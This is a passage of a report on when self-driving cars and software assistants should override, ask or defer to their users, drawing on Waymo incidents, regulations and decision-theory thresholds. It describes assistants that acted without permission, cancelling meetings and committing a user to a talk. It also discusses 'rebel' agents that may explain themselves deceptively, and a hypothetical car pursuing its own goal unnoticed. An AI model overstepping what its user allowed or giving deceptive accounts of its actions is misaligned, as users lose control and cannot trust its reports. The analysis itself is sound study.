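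These people chose to write to a regulator about a disputed decision, so they probably felt more strongly than most residents. They also got nothing in return for the inconvenience, whereas a passenger may forgive a strange stop if she still arrives on time. But a passenger who distrusts a driverless car can't step away from it as a pedestrian at the kerb can.

### A ride through a construction zone

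In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo from San Mateo towards their home in San Francisco. Slade told the local television station ABC7 (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026) that the car came to roadworks about five minutes along Highway 101. It tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo".

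He gave more detail in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. When the car first had trouble merging, he assumed it would pull over and they would be safe. Instead it accelerated down the closed lane for roughly 20 seconds, at about 70 miles an hour by his account, and he thought they were going to die. It then left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood, where a Waymo representative came on the line and asked whether they wanted to continue the ride. They declined and took an Uber home.

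The car had not chosen a new goal. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Slade was in one of the San Francisco area cars that led to a Waymo recall the following month. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to the company, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. These are errors in the tactical layer. The software may have ranked one danger above another, but it was still driving to an address that a passenger had entered.

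The ride still gives some idea of what passengers might feel in a car that ignored them. Slade said he felt "completely helpless". He couldn't get into the driver's seat, nobody was answering his call for help, and he believed he couldn't open the door. He also couldn't work out what the car was doing. He had inferred a sensible goal, pulling over, from its first movements, but then it accelerated. He couldn't tell at the time whether it had misread the cones or was avoiding something he couldn't see, and the difference would hardly have mattered to him at that speed.

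We can't tell from his account how much of his distress came from helplessness and how much from the danger. Anyone would be frightened in a closed lane at 70 miles an hour, even if a friend were driving. But he told CBS News that he did not want to feel the loss of his "autonomy" again, which suggests that losing control bothered him in itself. A passenger whose car took her smoothly to the wrong town would have less to fear, but she would have no more control over the trip than he did.

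Slade also used the service less afterwards. A month later he had taken only one more Waymo, though the company had offered him three free rides, and he said that getting in had been "kind of freaky". He told CBS News that he would find it hard to trust autonomous vehicles until there was an independent study and the company released its data. His reaction fits Muir and Moray's finding that any sign of incompetence lowers trust. This is evidence about acceptance from actual use, but it comes from one man, whose experience was dramatic enough to be covered on television.

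### The ban on freeway rides

Waymo stopped its freeway rides the day after the seven cars entered closed lanes. It had already restricted them that spring, after cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps six times in April. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant sending them new software to recognise roadworks better and slow down near them. According to its filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

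The same thing happened again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The 9 November incidents came three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Infobae explains that roadworks are difficult partly because these cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, which can become wrong overnight when a crew puts out cones.

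In another incident, on 6 November, highway patrol cars in San Francisco were carrying out a traffic break, in which officers weave across all the lanes with their lights on to slow everyone down. A Waymo tried to get past them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting his first traffic break without knowing what it was. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway, and he argues that almost any driver would. Much of driving depends on unwritten expectations like this one, which people on the road hold about each other and passengers hold about their cars.

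On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its other markets the same day, according to a spokesperson (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department will lift the ban once the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to situations such as construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

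Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The second came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo had finished the software update for the second recall before filing, but at the end of November it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. Each recall appeared to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

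The company reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents in closed lanes, and Rivers notes its claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both could be true even if the cars are hard to predict. A passenger can infer from a low crash rate that she will probably arrive unhurt, but not what the car will do when it meets a row of cones. The June recall also made it harder to predict the cars' behaviour from their record, because passengers had reason to think that the new software had solved the problem and could check only by riding through more roadworks.

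For now, Waymo has made its cars more predictable by keeping them off the roads where they surprised people. This has drawbacks for passengers. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that avoiding freeways could change the routes, length and cost of rides. A company could similarly limit a car that chose its own goals by letting it pick from only a few places the passenger already knew about. A left turn would then be easier to interpret, because the car would have fewer possible destinations.

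But a car pursuing its own goal could be harder to spot than one that drives through cones. In May, the police noticed the car because it was driving dangerously, and a Waymo representative spoke to Slade once it had stopped. A car that had decided to go to the coast would keep to the speed limit and stay out of closed lanes. It would look like any other robotaxi to the police, and perhaps to the company's own staff. The passenger might be the only person who knew anything was wrong.

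## When should a vehicle depart from what the passenger asked?

A vehicle has the best reason to depart from a passenger's request when following it would put someone in immediate danger. Even then, it usually only has to stop or briefly delay doing what she asked. It has less reason to take her somewhere else for her own good, because it will often be wrong about what she needs. Detours that benefit strangers or the operator generally need her agreement, although the police can sometimes overrule her. The evidence comes mainly from news reports about robotaxi passengers, vehicle regulations and proposals by roboticists. The findings on acceptance come from people who imagined being passengers.

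### Stopping before the destination

SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". To reach it, a car has to detect the problem, such as a failed sensor or weather it can't handle, and then work out what it can still do safely. If its steering works and its sensors detect a clear shoulder, it can leave the traffic lane. If it has lost most of its sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best option.

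UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, describes a simple version of this for cars with a driver. The car signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 110 kilometres an hour takes about eight seconds and 120 metres.

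On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. AFP expects the rules to come into force in January 2027, a date it got from a named UN official, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about a month after adoption.

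According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a May 2026 amendment also changed some of the language about stopping, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer phrase is weaker, since a car can reduce a risk without finding the safest possible place to stop.

A stop that protects the passenger can endanger other people. After a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, workers had to move more than 60 stranded Waymos, some of which were blocking emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*.

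A safe stop ends the trip without giving the car a new destination. The passenger may be stranded, but she can decide where to go next. The UN rules probably do little to regulate that decision. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system in the January draft performed the tactical and operational functions of driving. Choosing a destination is not one of those functions.

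### Should a car take an unresponsive passenger to hospital?

Robotaxi passengers often fall asleep, and a car can't shake them awake. Waymo's staff try to wake them through the speakers and check on them with the interior cameras. If that fails, company protocols often require staff to call 911. Emergency services in Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, the Los Angeles Times reports. Dispatchers treat a call as a possible heart attack if the staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. But only about 3 per cent of such calls end with an ambulance taking someone to hospital.

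At that rate, about three of the 99 passengers needed to go to hospital, and a car that drove every unresponsive passenger there would have taken the other 96 unnecessarily. If the 3 per cent comes from these 99 calls alone, the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to nearly 9 per cent. Even at 9 per cent, about ten of every eleven trips to hospital would be unnecessary.

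A car could use better evidence than a passenger's silence. Suppose it had a sensor that correctly identified 90 per cent of the people who needed hospital care and raised a false alarm for only 10 per cent of the rest. For every 1,000 unresponsive passengers, the results would be:

| | Need hospital | Do not need hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 27 | 97 |
| No alarm | 3 | 873 |

Only 27 of the 124 alarms, or 22 per cent, would be correct. The sensor misjudges few of the people it checks, but there are so many healthy sleepers that most of its alarms are false. For half its alarms to be correct, it would have to raise false alarms for fewer than 3 per cent of healthy sleepers. It would do even worse if it checked everyone with their eyes closed, because the Austin figure covers only people who had already failed to respond to a voice.

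Driving to hospital may also be the wrong response to the most serious emergencies. A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes, and a car without a driver can't provide them. It may be better for the car to stop where an ambulance can reach it, then unlock its doors. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb where Waymo operates, wants companies to agree on a standard way for crews to immobilise the cars, open the doors and reach the remote staff. Such a standard would help without requiring the car to diagnose anyone.

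Slate reported in 2016 that Joshua Neally, a lawyer in Missouri, had let his Tesla steer along a highway towards a hospital while he was in severe pain from a blood clot in his lungs. He decided to go, picked the hospital and drove the last stretch. In Red Hat's example of a car that takes a sick passenger to get care without being asked, the car would have to make the decision to go.

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo and woke up to find firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. He told the newspaper that the response made him even more likely to use Waymo, which he already rode four or five times a week. But the car had taken him where he asked and waited there. He might have felt differently if he had woken up outside an emergency department, especially if he then got a bill. Researchers who ask passengers about hospital diversions should describe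 false alarms as well as rescues, because almost everyone will approve of a car that saves a life.

### Detours for other people

A detour can improve traffic overall but leave the diverted passenger worse off than other travelers. Suppose 1,000 cars have to cross a river each morning. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 100 cars that use it. If everyone looks for the fastest route, they all take the bridge, which then also takes 20 minutes. If a traffic manager sends 500 cars round the ring road, the bridge takes 15 minutes and the average trip falls to 17.5, but the diverted cars still take 20.

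The passengers on the ring road are no worse off than before, but each of them could now save five minutes by switching to the bridge. A car that serves only its passenger would switch, and if enough cars did the same, the benefit would disappear. Passengers might accept being kept on the ring road if they took turns. They would have more reason to object if the company kept the bridge for customers who paid extra.

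*Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports two studies of a much more extreme conflict, in which people imagined riding in a car that had to put either its passenger or pedestrians at risk. When there was one pedestrian, people were more likely to trust and use a car that protected the passenger. When there were several, they mostly showed no preference. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2016 that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather ride in one that protected its passenger.

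These results are little help in predicting whether a passenger would give up five minutes to ease congestion. She may accept the delay because it is short, or resent it because nobody's life is at stake. The results do suggest that asking people which car is best for society is a poor way to find out which one they would use.

### When the police are involved

Police can change a trip without the passenger's agreement, regardless of whether the car's software rates the new goal as good for her. Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has let emergency officials mark out an area that robotaxis must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. If the nurse's street is inside the area, her car may have to drop her at the edge. An officer can also take control of the car directly. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*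 reports that during a shooting in Austin, a Waymo was in the way of an ambulance until an officer spoke to the company through the car's external speaker, got in and drove it off. Waymo said the car had already begun a U-turn to clear the way.

In those cases, the passenger loses time or ends up in the wrong place. Using a car to hold someone for the police is more serious. On 6 July 2026, two teenagers in San Mateo, California, were drinking in a Waymo and firing what looked like a gun out of the window. A Waymo representative saw the boys on the interior camera and called the police, according to Fox LA's *Teens detained in California after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns in Waymo* (2026), although the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo reports teen riders for bad behavior* (2026) describes the car itself as contacting them. The car stopped in a car park, where officers surrounded it and found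 a toy that fires water beads.

Waymo's staff had disabled the car and told the boys that it was having trouble. Stumpf reports in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* that a police spokesperson called this a "ruse" that gave officers time to get into position. The police also said the boys could have got out at any time, so the boys kept some control, but the lie gave them a reason to stay in the car.

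Stopping was reasonable, since the staff thought they had seen someone firing a gun near other people. The lie is harder to judge. Telling people who may be armed that the police are coming could be dangerous, but future passengers who are told their car has a fault now have reason to doubt it. That doubt affects everyone who uses the service, most of whom will never do anything that interests the police.

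### Guide dogs and rebel machines

Guide dogs learn to disobey some commands. If the dog stops when a blind person wants to cross a road, the person can say "hop up" to tell it to move on, but a trained dog will ignore the command if a car is coming. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, propose that engineers build a robot that can do the same. They call this behaviour intelligent disobedience.

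The robot would need standing objectives, such as keeping its handler safe. It would then work out the handler's current goal, usually a destination, and how the handler plans to get there. If the plan conflicts with a standing objective, the robot might resolve the conflict by waiting for a car to pass, leading the handler to another crossing, or refusing to go. The first two options delay the handler or change the route but keep the destination. Mirsky and Stone don't count a wheelchair that stops before it hits a wall as an example of this, because it doesn't reason about where its user is trying to go.

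Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adds that a robot should look further ahead than the next command. If a safe turn leads to a crossing that the handler can't manage, the robot should suggest a different route before they reach it. This leaves more time for discussion than a refusal at the kerb. Passengers could likewise benefit if a car raised a problem with the route before joining the freeway.

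Mirsky also describes a car that breaks the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical crisis. Speeding is much riskier than a dog's refusal to move. The Austin figures suggest that a car that treated every unresponsive passenger as an emergency would usually be speeding for someone who was asleep, and it would endanger other road users too. A dog can also be wrong to refuse to cross, but that mistake normally causes only a short delay.

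Coman and Aha (2018), in *AI Rebel Agents*, define a broader class of machines that can oppose the goals or plans people give them, or the attitudes and behaviour of others. They argue that such a machine could improve safety, act ethically, carry out tasks more correctly or offer a different point of view. They also discuss how a machine could explain its rebellion with its own account of events, which may be sincere or deceptive. Waymo's staff gave the boys in San Mateo a deceptive account. A car that could invent such an account itself would be much harder to trust, because the passenger couldn't tell from its explanation whether it was protecting her or serving someone else.

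Mirsky and Stone's *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (2021) classifies a robot's rebellion by whose interests it serves. A robot might take a detour for fuel so that it can keep working, which also helps its handler. It might instead use its sensors to collect research data that has nothing to do with the handler, or work against the handler. Mirsky and Stone count only rebellion that assists the handler as intelligent disobedience, so a car that took the coast road because of its own motive to see new places would not qualify.

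Their earlier paper draws this line less firmly. It allows a robot's standing objectives to include saving battery power or collecting data to improve itself. A company that followed it could list its own interests alongside the passenger's safety, and then describe a detour to update its maps as intelligent disobedience. Mirsky's later paper avoids this problem by assuming that the machine and the person have fully aligned objectives. That assumption suits a guide robot better than a robotaxi, whose operator must also consider other customers and its own profits. All three papers are proposals, and none tests whether people would accept being disobeyed.

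### Paternalism and consent given in advance

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. The usual objection is that adults have the right to take risks with their own lives, even foolish ones, and that other people often misjudge what is good for them. Mirsky and Stone accept that intelligent disobedience may conflict with respect for a person's autonomy, and that designers become accountable for a robot's decisions once they let it override its handler.

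The philosopher John Stuart Mill's version of the objection, in *On Liberty* (1859), allows some interference. He imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill argued that anyone may pull the man back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky and the man knows it, others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. A guide dog that ignores "hop up" when a car is approaching is like the person who pulls the man back, because the handler doesn't know about the car.

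A vehicle may also be justified in departing from a passenger's request if she agreed to this in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him if he begs. When they ignore his pleas, they are following his earlier decision. Similarly, while sober and awake, a passenger could tell a robotaxi company to call her sister if she doesn't wake up, or to take her to hospital if she has a seizure.

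This consent is only as good as the passenger's understanding of what she agreed to. A guide dog's new handler trains with it for about two weeks and can learn when it will refuse a command. A robotaxi passenger may just tap "accept" on a long set of terms. Reason's *If You Get Drunk and Brandish a Fake Gun in a Waymo* (2026) argues that the teenagers in San Mateo agreed to the company's rules by choosing to ride, but also notes that they were too young to use the service without someone breaking those rules. That makes them a poor example of informed consent. The terms warned riders about cameras and banned weapons, so an adult who had read them would have little reason to complain about being watched. She would have a better complaint about being lied to, an objection Reason also considers reasonable.

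A passenger's advance consent also can't settle obligations to other people. She can accept the risk of a false alarm for herself, but she can't accept, on a cyclist's behalf, the risk that her speeding car poses.

### A drunk passenger asks to get out on the freeway

Suppose the nurse, drunk, takes a robotaxi home from a party at one in the morning. On the freeway she says, "Let me out here." The car could stop on the shoulder, take the next exit and let her out somewhere safe, or ignore the request and take her home.

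If a drunk passenger asks to get out on a freeway, the car should normally take the next exit and let her out there. This delays her by a few minutes but probably still gives her what she wants. The paternalism objection has little force here, because a person on foot among fast traffic also endangers drivers. Her drunkenness hardly matters, since the car should do the same for a sober passenger. It should tell her straight away what it is doing and how long it will take, or she may think it has ignored her and try to open the door.

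Her drunkenness matters more once the car has left the freeway. The car may offer to take her home or call a friend, but if she still wants to get out at a lit petrol station, driving on would replace her goal with one chosen by the car or its operator. Many drunk people can decide to get out of a car, and some have good reasons, such as feeling sick. If she can't say where she is or stay upright, she may no longer be able to make that decision, and the car should stay parked while someone from the company talks to her and gets help.

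Her earlier instructions could change the answer. Suppose that before the party she told the car to take her home whatever she said later. The car then has better grounds for asking her to reconsider, and perhaps for driving on after one half-hearted request. If she keeps insisting, it should still let her out somewhere safe. She may have remembered that her sister lives nearby, or another passenger may be frightening her. Odysseus knew exactly which danger he would face and when it would end before he had his crew tie him to the mast, but she could not have planned for these situations when she gave the instruction.

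In some emergencies, the next exit is too far away. If the cabin is filling with smoke, the car should pull onto the shoulder and let the passenger out at once, no matter how drunk she is.

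## How can a designer decide whether the vehicle should act, ask or stay silent?

A vehicle should act on a guess about the passenger's destination only when the guess is very likely to be right and a mistake would be easy to undo. When it is less sure it should ask, and when it has little idea it should stay silent. A designer can use decision theory to set exact thresholds for these choices if they can specify how likely the guess is to be right and how much each outcome matters to the passenger. The evidence comes from formal models, computer tests on records of people's movements, and a trial of office software. None of it involved passengers, and all of it concerns inferred goals.

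### Guessing where someone is going

In *Predestination*, Krumm and Horvitz (2006) described a program that guesses a driver's destination and revises the guess during the trip. They used GPS receivers in cars to record 7,335 trips by 169 drivers, nearly all from the Seattle area. They divided the area into 1,600 one-kilometre squares, and the program estimated the probability that each square was the destination.

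The program uses Bayes' rule, as the nurse did when her car turned left on the way home. Its prior comes mainly from where the driver's earlier trips ended. Using only those places would rule out any new destination, because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities and a place that starts at zero stays at zero. The program therefore reserves some probability for unvisited squares. It gives part of this to squares near the driver's usual destinations and divides the rest by land cover, so commercial districts get more than lakes.

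Once the car is moving, the program checks how well the route so far fits each possible destination:

efficiency = (driving time from the start − driving time from here) / time spent driving so far

Suppose the nurse has been driving herself for 10 minutes. The hospital was 20 minutes from her home and is now 12 minutes away, so its score is 0.8. The beach was 30 minutes away and is now 20, so its score is 1. Drivers usually take fairly direct routes, so this evidence favours the beach. The hospital may still be the better guess if she goes there five days a week. The program also accounts for how long car trips usually last, which makes very distant places less likely.

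Halfway through a trip, the program's best guess had a median error of 2 kilometres when the program had records of nearly all the driver's usual destinations. The error was 3 kilometres when the program had only the records from earlier days, and about 5 kilometres for a simple version that used only past destinations. Even with an error of 2 kilometres, a passenger who got out at the predicted spot would be about a 25-minute walk from their destination.

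Later programs use the time of day, which Krumm and Horvitz left out although they expected it to help. *A Foundational Individual Mobility Prediction Model based on Open-Source Large Language Models* (2025) gives a language model the time, weekday and length of a person's past visits, and tells it to consider how often and when the person goes to each place. A program like this could learn that the nurse goes to the hospital at seven on Tuesdays and to the sea on Saturdays.

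Newer programs also make better use of the route, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the Seattle figures. *TraveL* (2026) describes one that was given between half and seven eighths of each route. Its predictions for trips in Porto were off by 0.67 kilometres on average, compared with 0.75 for an earlier program called Trembr. Trembr's error in Tokyo was 1.76 kilometres, so accuracy in one city is a poor guide to accuracy in another. *TrajMamba* (2025) reports larger improvements over a different program, but its test hid only the last five recorded points of each trip, by which time a vehicle heading to the wrong place would nearly have arrived.

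The programs that infer a destination from the route depend on the driver knowing where to go. A robotaxi picks its own route, so the route contains no evidence of where the passenger wants to go. If she hasn't given an address, the car has to guess her destination before it sets off, using her habits, the time and perhaps her calendar.

Guesses from habits alone are much less accurate. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested how well a language model could pick a person's next location from 100 candidates. The model's first choice was right in 5.6 per cent of cases with no record of the person's movements, and in 18.5 per cent with a six-day record. Adding the person's attributes made almost no difference. In 44.7 per cent of cases the person went somewhere not in their record, and the model got 0.4 per cent of these right, which is worse than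 choosing at random. A program that considered only places the person had already visited could have scored at most 55.3 per cent.

That test covered people's movements in general, not only car trips, and a car with a year of records would encounter fewer new places. Some trips are also far easier to predict than the average. A car may predict a weekday commute with 95 per cent confidence and a Sunday afternoon trip with almost none, so it needs a rule for what to do at each level of confidence.

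### From confidence to action

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived such a rule for an email assistant called LookOut. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. These options roughly correspond to Levels 0, 2 and 4 on the scale of initiative.

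The designer first gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Suppose the nurse gets into a car on Thursday morning without entering an address, and the car guesses that she wants to go to the hospital. The utilities might be:

| | She wants the hospital | She wants to go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent and wait for an address | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ask "Hospital?" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
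| Set off | 1 | 0 |

If the passenger does want to go to the hospital, the vehicle saves her the most trouble by setting off. If it asks, she only has to say yes, and if it stays silent, she has to enter the address. If she wants to go somewhere else, staying silent does no harm, asking is a small nuisance, and setting off takes her the wrong way.

The car doesn't know which column applies, so it weights the two by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that she wants the hospital, the expected utilities are:

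- **Silent:** 0.6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.4*p*
- **Ask:** 0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 + 0.1*p*
- **Act:** 1*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = *p*

The car chooses the option with the highest value. Silence and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.4*p* = 0.8 + 0.1*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.8 + 0.1*p* = *p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.89. The car should therefore stay silent below 40 per cent confidence, ask between 40 and 89 per cent, and set off by itself above that. At 70 per cent confidence, for example, it should still ask, even though it would be right more often than not.

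The upper threshold depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong trip would make the nurse miss her shift, the designer might value it at −2, and the threshold rises to 97 per cent. If the car is still at the kerb and she can cancel with a word, the designer might value a wrong start at 0.5, and the threshold falls to 75 per cent. The lower threshold stays at 40 per cent in both cases because it depends only on the values given to staying silent and asking.

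Horvitz points out that the utilities also change with the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should need more confidence before acting. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. If the nurse is late and the utility of silence is only 0.3 when she wants the hospital, the car should start asking when the probability that she wants to go there reaches 25 per cent.

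The rule can also include Level 3, where the car announces the trip and goes unless the passenger objects. Suppose an announcement is worth 0.97 if she wants the trip. If she doesn't want it, the announcement is worth 0.75 if she objects in time and 0 otherwise. If she would object in time nine times out of ten, announcing is the best choice when the car is between 64 and 96 per cent confident that she wants the trip. If she is dozing and would object only half the time, the range narrows to 86 to 93 per cent. If she is asleep, announcing is never better than acting without an announcement. A car that uses Level 3 therefore needs to estimate whether the passenger is listening as well as what she wants.

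By these thresholds, a car that predicted no better than the language model with six days of records would usually stay silent. It could act alone only on trips where it had good reason to be far more confident than average. Its confidence would also have to be accurate. If the car is 95 per cent confident in predictions that are right only 80 per cent of the time, it will set off when it should have asked.

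### What the rule leaves out

Horvitz warns against bothering users needlessly, but the basic calculation treats each question as if it were the first. The nurse may not mind hearing "Hospital?" once, but may be tired of it after a month. If irritation reduces the value of asking by another 0.1, the car should stay silent up to 60 per cent confidence and act alone from 78 per cent. The lower threshold for acting is awkward, because a passenger who is tired of questions gets a car that makes more decisions without her. Once the irritation reaches about 0.16, the car should never ask. It then sets off whenever its confidence is at least 71 per cent, which would put her on the wrong road in up to 29 per cent of such cases. A designer who wants to avoid this could let irritation raise the threshold for asking but not lower the threshold for acting.

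The utilities also leave out the loss of predictability. Even when the car guesses correctly, a passenger who knows that it sometimes sets off by itself has to check where it is going. Suppose this lowers her utility by 0.05 whenever the car acts alone. The value of acting falls to *p* − 0.05, and the upper threshold rises from 89 to 94 per cent. With a reduction of 0.1, the threshold reaches 100 per cent, and the car should always ask before acting.

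| What changes | Ask from | Act alone from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 89% |
| A wrong trip is worth −2 | 40% | 97% |
| A wrong trip is worth 0.5 | 40% | 75% |
| Silence is worth 0.3 if she wants the trip | 25% | 89% |
| Each question costs a further 0.1 | 60% | 78% |
| Unpredictability costs 0.05 | 40% | 94% |
| Unpredictability costs 0.1 | 40% | Never |

The last row does not depend on how bad a wrong trip is. Even if the car is certain, acting is worth 1 and asking is worth 0.9, so it can gain at most 0.1 by sparing her the question. If wondering where the car is going bothers her more than answering a question, the car should ask however good its predictions are.

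This still understates the problem, because the rule treats each decision separately, while the passenger is affected by how the car behaves over many trips. Suppose the car is 95 per cent sure of the destination on a third of its trips. Acting is worth 0.055 more than asking on each of those trips, which averages less than 0.02 per trip over all trips. If the passenger has to be slightly more watchful on every trip because the car sometimes acts without asking, she could easily lose more than that.

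Thresholds also make a car's behaviour look arbitrary to passengers. The car may ask the nurse before leaving on Monday, when its confidence is 88 per cent, and leave without asking on Tuesday, when its confidence is 90 per cent. She can't see that change. The fixed commuting hours in Tesla's navigation system are a cruder guide to what the driver wants, but the driver can learn them in a week. A designer could combine the two approaches by using the calculation to choose a few regular trips on which the car may act without asking, and having it ask about everything else.

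Finally, nobody knows the utilities exactly. If the designer is unsure how bad a wrong trip would be, the rule requires the average of the possible values, and using the most likely value instead can be a serious mistake. Suppose a wrong trip is worth 0.5 nine times out of ten, but −10 the tenth time, because the passenger misses an operation or ends up somewhere unsafe. The most likely value, 0.5, gives a threshold of 75 per cent, while the average, −0.55, gives 93 per cent.

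Passengers also differ from one another. LookOut came with default utilities but let users change them or set the two thresholds directly. But few robotaxi passengers would want to rate a wrong trip on a numerical scale. Zepf and colleagues' models could suggest defaults for different functions, though not for individual passengers.

Horvitz also suggests that an uncertain system can do less and do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and let the user choose. If a car infers that the nurse is crossing the river but can't tell whether she wants the hospital or the shops, it could start towards the bridge and ask on the way. This works as long as both routes start the same way and she is in fact crossing the river.

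### When nobody answers

The value of asking depends on getting an answer, and passengers may be asleep, on the phone or wearing headphones. A research group at the University of Southern California had the same problem with Electric Elves, software that managed its members' working days. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the system, which ten members of the group used heavily from June to December 2000. Each had a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give presentations, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page.

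In an early version, Friday learned from its user's past choices which action to take, and also learned when to ask first. If it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit, after which Friday acted on its own if the user had not replied within five minutes. They report four dramatic failures from this version:

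- One Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

The last of these was a commitment, since other people could then expect Tambe to speak. It happened because the software had learned a poor rule from too little evidence and treated silence as permission. These two faults could easily occur together in a car. The time limit was reasonable for a delay of a few minutes but not for a cancellation or a promise, which are harder to take back.

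The researchers replaced the time limit with a calculation that plans several steps ahead. It considers how good a decision the user or the assistant would make, how likely the user is to reply at each moment, and how the cost of waiting grows. It can also pay a small cost to buy time, for instance by delaying a meeting by 15 minutes so that the user has longer to reply. For a small meeting in which the user played an active part and was in the office, a simplified version of the model gave these expected values:

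| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 |
| Ask, then act if there is no reply | 41.9 |
| Ask, delay the meeting, then act if there is no reply | 42.05 |

Asking first helped a great deal as long as the assistant could take the decision back. When the user was away from the department and only a passive participant in a large meeting, asking first was no better than acting at once, and a delay would have made things worse.

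A car could keep a passenger's options open in similar ways. If the nurse doesn't answer a question about the pharmacy, the car can stay on the road that leads to both the pharmacy and the hospital, then ask again before the turn. If she doesn't answer a question about a restaurant, it can reserve a table with free cancellation. It should not treat her silence as permission to buy a nonrefundable ticket, because she may have her headphones on and not have heard the question.

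The new Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these were delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of the delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants never repeated the first version's catastrophic mistakes, and that the remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers tested the system on their own group and two of them were among the first version's victims. Still, the trial involved real meetings and promises, which no simulator study of vehicles has offered.

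Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Utilities like those in the nurse's example would not include this burden of unpredictability, since the assistant may have made no mistake on any of those days. A robotaxi passenger might similarly learn to speak up quickly at the start of a ride, before the car decides for her.

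Copying one of Friday's behaviours into a car would be dangerous. As the penalty for keeping people waiting rose, Friday at first asked its user more often, and then less often. When the penalty was very high, it acted alone rather than wait for a reply, even though its decisions were poor. Doing nothing also carries a high penalty when people are waiting in a meeting room, but a car that already has a destination can usually do better by continuing towards it. A designer should include that option in the calculation, because otherwise the car may decide without the passenger just because the decision is urgent.

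### When the guess contradicts an order

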